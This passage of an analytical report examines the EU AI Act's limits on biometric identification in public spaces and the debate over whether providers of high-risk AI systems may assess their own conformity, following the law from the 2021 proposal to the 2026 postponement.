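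The authorities argued against each of the limits that Greens/EFA members had criticised. They said that identifying people later from recorded footage is not always less intrusive than identifying them live. If the police can identify everyone at a political protest from the recordings, people may stay away from the next one. They also found "significant delay" unclear, and pointed out that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours.

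In its preamble, the Commission justified treating live identification differently from identification in recordings. It argued that live identification has immediate consequences and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result before an officer stops someone. This is a good reason for extra safeguards against mistaken arrests, but it does not address the protester who fears being correctly identified. Recordings are worse in one respect, because the police can decide months later whom to look for.

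The EDPB and EDPS wrote that facial recognition for private security threatens privacy in the same way as police use. This is mostly convincing, although a shop cannot arrest anyone, and customers who dislike its cameras can often go elsewhere. The better argument for leaving companies out of Article 5 was that the GDPR already restricted them, but the two authorities, which enforce or oversee data protection law, still wanted an explicit ban.

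They objected that, under the police exceptions, the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify using the systems continuously. If a judge approved one week of scanning at the main station for each suspect, 52 suspects a year would be enough to keep the cameras running permanently, and any large city has more than 52 people wanted for offences on the list. Each authorisation might be reasonable on its own, but the limits in time and space would restrict each search, not the total number of searches. A cap on total hours, like the optional one in the leaked draft, would have dealt with this problem better than a judge who sees one request at a time.

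The heads of the two bodies, Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that remote biometric identification in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places", according to *EDPS and EDPB’s Joint Opinion on European Commission AI Act Proposals*. That is true of a permanent system with a large database, but it is an exaggeration for a three-hour search for one child if the system immediately deletes the data of everyone who does not match. The authorities did not discuss such a search in their reasons for a ban. Their wording, like that of the April letter, was also too broad. Read literally, a ban on automated recognition of faces in public places would stop people unlocking their phones in a café.

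Still, the opinion supports the claim that the ban was too narrow, since a delay in identification or a different camera owner makes little difference to the people being watched. The evidence on the exceptions is more mixed. The exception for suspects was too wide, but the procedure was a real restriction, and the authorities did not show that a tightly limited exception for missing children would be unacceptable.

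### From the proposal to Frankfurt station

Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that in March 2022 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who negotiated on the law for the group, proposed amendments to the preamble that called for an outright ban on live police identification and deleted the passages on authorisation and national law. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted a ban close to what the group wanted, covering real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces by anyone, without exceptions. Its text allowed searches of recorded footage only with judicial authorisation, and only if they were targeted and connected to a specific serious crime that had already taken place. In *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Greens/EFA announced that MEPs had voted to "fully ban" biometric mass surveillance, and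 Lagodinsky called the new prohibitions "a big win for our group".

The Council did not accept the wider ban. After negotiations in December 2023, civil rights advocates complained that the agreed law did not ban mass surveillance of public places, Courthouse News reported. The final Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025 according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, again covers only real-time identification by or for law enforcement. It is stricter about suspects. The maximum sentence must be at least four years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows, and a new list of 16 offences leaves out fraud and product piracy. In urgent cases the police have 24 hours to request authorisation. But the exception for terrorism now includes a "genuine and foreseeable" threat as well as a present one. For recorded footage, the law requires authorisation for some searches but not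 for the first identification of a suspect. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) criticise this gap in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a motion for the German Left party.

They also report that in summer 2025 the area around Frankfurt's main station became the first place in Germany with regular live facial recognition. On 10 July 2026 the Bundestag voted to allow AI cameras that recognise both faces and behaviour at railway stations across the country, according to Schwarzbeck's *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Datenschützer warnt vor biometrischer Echtzeit-Erkennung* (2026) reports that the interior minister of Baden-Württemberg wants to use live identification to prevent terrorism, and that the state's data protection commissioner has warned that errors would be serious. By September, the federal government and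 many of the states were expanding police powers to use AI, including for monitoring public spaces, according to Jennissen's *KI für alle* (2026). The ban on biometric identification does not apply to software that only flags unusual behaviour, which Breyer had objected to in 2020, because such software does not identify anyone.

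## Why did they object to providers assessing their own high-risk systems?

Under Article 43 of the proposal, most providers of stand-alone high-risk software, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess welfare claims, would have carried out the conformity assessment themselves. Greens/EFA members wanted an independent body to do it.

### Who would have checked what

An annex to the proposal named eight areas in which stand-alone AI software could be high-risk. Providers would have assessed their own systems in seven of them: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, policing, migration and the courts. Article 43, as reproduced in Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, stated that this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A company selling software to predict reoffending,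 or to help officials examine asylum claims, could therefore have declared its own product compliant. Banks' credit-scoring systems would instead have been assessed as part of banking supervision.

The eighth area was biometric identification. A company selling facial recognition needed a notified body to examine its quality management and technical documentation, unless it had fully applied harmonised standards, in which case it could choose to assess itself. The European standards organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

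The Commission assumed in its *Impact Assessment* (2021) that many of the standards would be ready within three to four years, at about the time the law began to apply. On that timetable, facial recognition companies could have avoided an outside check from the first day, despite von der Leyen's assurance that a third party would assess all their systems. Notified bodies would then have had no compulsory work in any of the eight areas.

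Notified bodies would still have assessed some AI in products such as medical devices, which already had to follow EU safety laws. The manufacturer would have used the procedure in the product law. That procedure often requires assessment by a notified body, although many of these laws also let a manufacturer check its own product if it applies harmonised standards.

The standards therefore mattered a great deal. The Commission wanted the law to set general requirements and the standards to supply the technical detail, because standards are easier to update than laws. This approach works well for the strength of a lift cable, but less well for the proposal's demand that training data be "sufficiently" representative. Somebody has to decide how much worse a system may perform for women or disabled people, and that is a political decision. Private organisations write the standards, consumer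 groups often lack the staff and money to take part, and the Parliament cannot veto the result.

### A hiring tool from design to CE marking

Software for sorting CVs is one of the examples of high-risk AI on the European Commission's *AI Act* web page. Under the proposal, a company developing such software would have to identify and reduce risks during development, choose suitable training data, and design the software to keep logs and allow a recruiter to oversee it. The company would also have to write technical documentation and set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for things like testing and data handling.

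Before the first sale, the provider's own staff would have checked the documentation, the quality management system and the development process against the legal requirements. If they were satisfied, the provider would have signed a declaration of conformity, registered the software in an EU database and added the CE marking. It could then have sold the software throughout the EU without any authority or auditor seeing the documentation.

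The staff would have had to make some difficult judgements. Suppose the training data consist of past hiring decisions, and four out of five people hired were men. The staff must decide whether the data are representative enough, knowing that a "no" will delay the sale. They may be honest, and they probably know the software better than an auditor, but they have a reason to give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

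A mistake at this stage can affect many people. If 200 employers each use the tool on 1,000 applicants before an authority notices the problem, 200,000 people will have gone through a faulty selection process. Few are likely to complain, since applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

The company would have had to repeat the assessment after any substantial change to the software, except for changes it had planned and documented in advance, such as those in a system that continues to learn from new data.

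### Certification, complaints and enforcement

In the Greens/EFA press release of 21 April 2021, van Sparrentak said that AI systems used in social security, lending and health insurance had repeatedly proved "prone to error" and could have "disastrous consequences for people's lives". She concluded that all high-risk applications "must require certification".

She did not mention self-assessment or Article 43, but under the proposal only notified bodies issued certificates, while a provider that assessed itself signed a declaration. Taken literally, her request was for an outside check on every high-risk system, which Kolaja had also asked for after the leak. When she praised the planned screening in 2020, the Commission had not yet decided who would do it.

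Certification would not have helped with one of her three examples, health insurance. The proposal did not list health insurance systems as high-risk, so they would have needed neither self-assessment nor certification. The final Act added them to the list.

The Commission only partly provided the right to complain that she wanted. It intended the authorities to follow up complaints, but in its impact assessment it had discarded "effective redress" as a requirement for high-risk systems. The final Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale.

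Her comparison with the GDPR's weak enforcement is good, because the GDPR also relies on companies to document their own compliance and on national authorities to check it later. Passive authorities do some harm even when an auditor has examined a hiring tool, but they do more when only the provider has, because then nobody independent ever examines it.

In the same press release, Breyer said the group would seek clear liability rules for cases such as discriminatory hiring decisions. The threat of damages gives a provider a financial reason to assess its software honestly. But the threat is weak if rejected applicants cannot find out what went wrong, so Kolaja had wanted providers to bear the burden of proof.

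### Why the Commission chose self-assessment

In its impact assessment, the Commission considered requiring outside assessment for all high-risk systems and rejected the idea. It argued that expertise for auditing AI "is just about to be accumulated". In the preamble to the proposal, it added that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

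The Commission's best argument for self-assessment is that outside assessors may lack expertise in AI. An organisation that has long certified lifts knows how to test a brake, but may not know how to test whether a CV filter discriminates. If only a few organisations could do this work, providers would have to wait for them, and the delay would hurt a start-up with one product more than a large company. Outside assessment also costs money, though the Commission wanted notified bodies to charge small companies less.

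The Commission relied on checks after the sale to catch what self-assessment missed. Market surveillance authorities would be able to inspect companies, demand source code and data, order a company to withdraw a system and impose fines. These are strong powers, but the Commission made its case for self-assessment conditional on authorities having "adequate resources", which each member state would have to provide.

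The consultation on the White Paper only partly supported the Commission's proposal. According to the Commission's impact assessment, 62% of respondents wanted a combination of checks before and after a system reached the market, as the Commission proposed. That left open who should do the first check, and more respondents supported outside assessment of high-risk applications (28%) than self-assessment (21%). Industry and business respondents also put the combination first, but their second choice was self-assessment. The Commission chose self-assessment for most stand-alone systems, although it had less support than outside assessment among respondents as a whole.

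A shortage of auditors is a reason to introduce outside assessment gradually, for example by starting with policing and migration. The Commission instead gave itself the power to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment had worked and whether notified bodies had enough capacity, but it set no date for doing so. This could prolong the shortage, because few organisations will train AI auditors while the law creates little demand for them.

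### What Geese's amendments would have changed

Geese turned the demand for outside assessment into amendments dated 13 June 2022. Geese wanted to rename Article 43 "Third party conformity assessment" and remove the option of self-assessment for stand-alone systems, including the exemption for biometric providers that followed standards. According to Parltrack, Lagodinsky submitted many amendments with the same numbers and text.

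| System | Proposal (2021) | Geese's amendments (2022) | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring or welfare software | Provider | Independent body | Provider |
| Facial recognition | Notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied standards | Independent body | Notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied standards |
| AI in a medical device | Procedure in product law, sometimes with an opt-out for following standards | Procedure in product law, without the opt-out | Procedure in product law, sometimes with an opt-out for following standards |

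Independent assessment has its own conflict of interest, because the provider chooses the notified body and pays its fee. An assessor with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. Geese tried to limit this problem with waiting periods. Notified bodies and their employees could not have assessed a provider if they had provided it with any service in the previous 12 months. Assessors who left their jobs would also have had to wait 12 months before working for the provider or a business association it belonged to. Even with these rules, the provider would have chosen its assessor.

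Geese also proposed a less practical amendment, under which the notifying authority, rather than the provider, would write the declaration of conformity after the outside assessment. Notifying authorities approve and supervise the notified bodies, and do not normally examine individual AI systems. They would have had to either vouch for software they knew only from the notified body's report or repeat the assessment.

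The Parliament's lead committees did not go as far as Geese wanted. The European Parliament's *DRAFT Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (9 May 2023) referred to third-party assessments "when so required", which implies that some high-risk systems would not need them.

The final Act kept the Commission's basic division between biometrics and the other seven high-risk areas. A biometric provider that has applied the standards can still choose between internal control and a notified body, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* shows. The Commission also kept its power to extend outside assessment to the other areas, according to the copy of the Act on Springlex. The critics gained something on biometrics, because the rules for that area now also cover emotion recognition and software that sorts people by their bodily features. The proposal had required a notified body only for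 remote identification.

The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Commission rejected this idea in 2021, arguing that users would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway. The new duty could reveal problems that a provider missed, since an employer knows its own applicants better than a software company does, but the customer would still be assessing its own use of the system.

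### Late standards and missing assessors

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Parliament approved a postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation is part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital rules.

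In its preamble, the European Union blames the postponement on late standards and on delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. These delays support the Commission's warning about auditors. If the Act had required outside assessment in all eight areas, many more providers would now depend on assessors who are not ready. But the Commission had also promised standards for providers to follow and authorities to check their work after the sale, and both were late too. How well providers assess themselves remains unknown, because the duty to do so has not yet begun.

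Facial recognition providers can choose self-assessment only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, are available. If neither exists when the delay ends in December 2027, providers will need a notified body, and von der Leyen's assurance will be accurate until one becomes available.

The 2026 law makes it easier to become a notified body under the AI Act. An organisation can seek approval under both the Act and product laws with a single application, where those laws allow it. Organisations already approved under product laws can assess AI in products covered by those laws straight away if they meet certain conditions, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This should help with medical devices, but not with hiring or welfare software, whose providers still don't need a notified body.

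The law partly provides the European supervision that van Sparrentak had wanted since 2020. The Commission's AI Office will now supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, it will also supervise systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the general-purpose model they run on. It can inspect and fine these companies, so enforcement against large platforms will depend less on how active one national authority is.

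Older systems may go unassessed for much longer. A provider that puts a CV filter on sale in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after the duties begin, without any assessment under the Act, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An employer could still buy that filter in 2029. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare software, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
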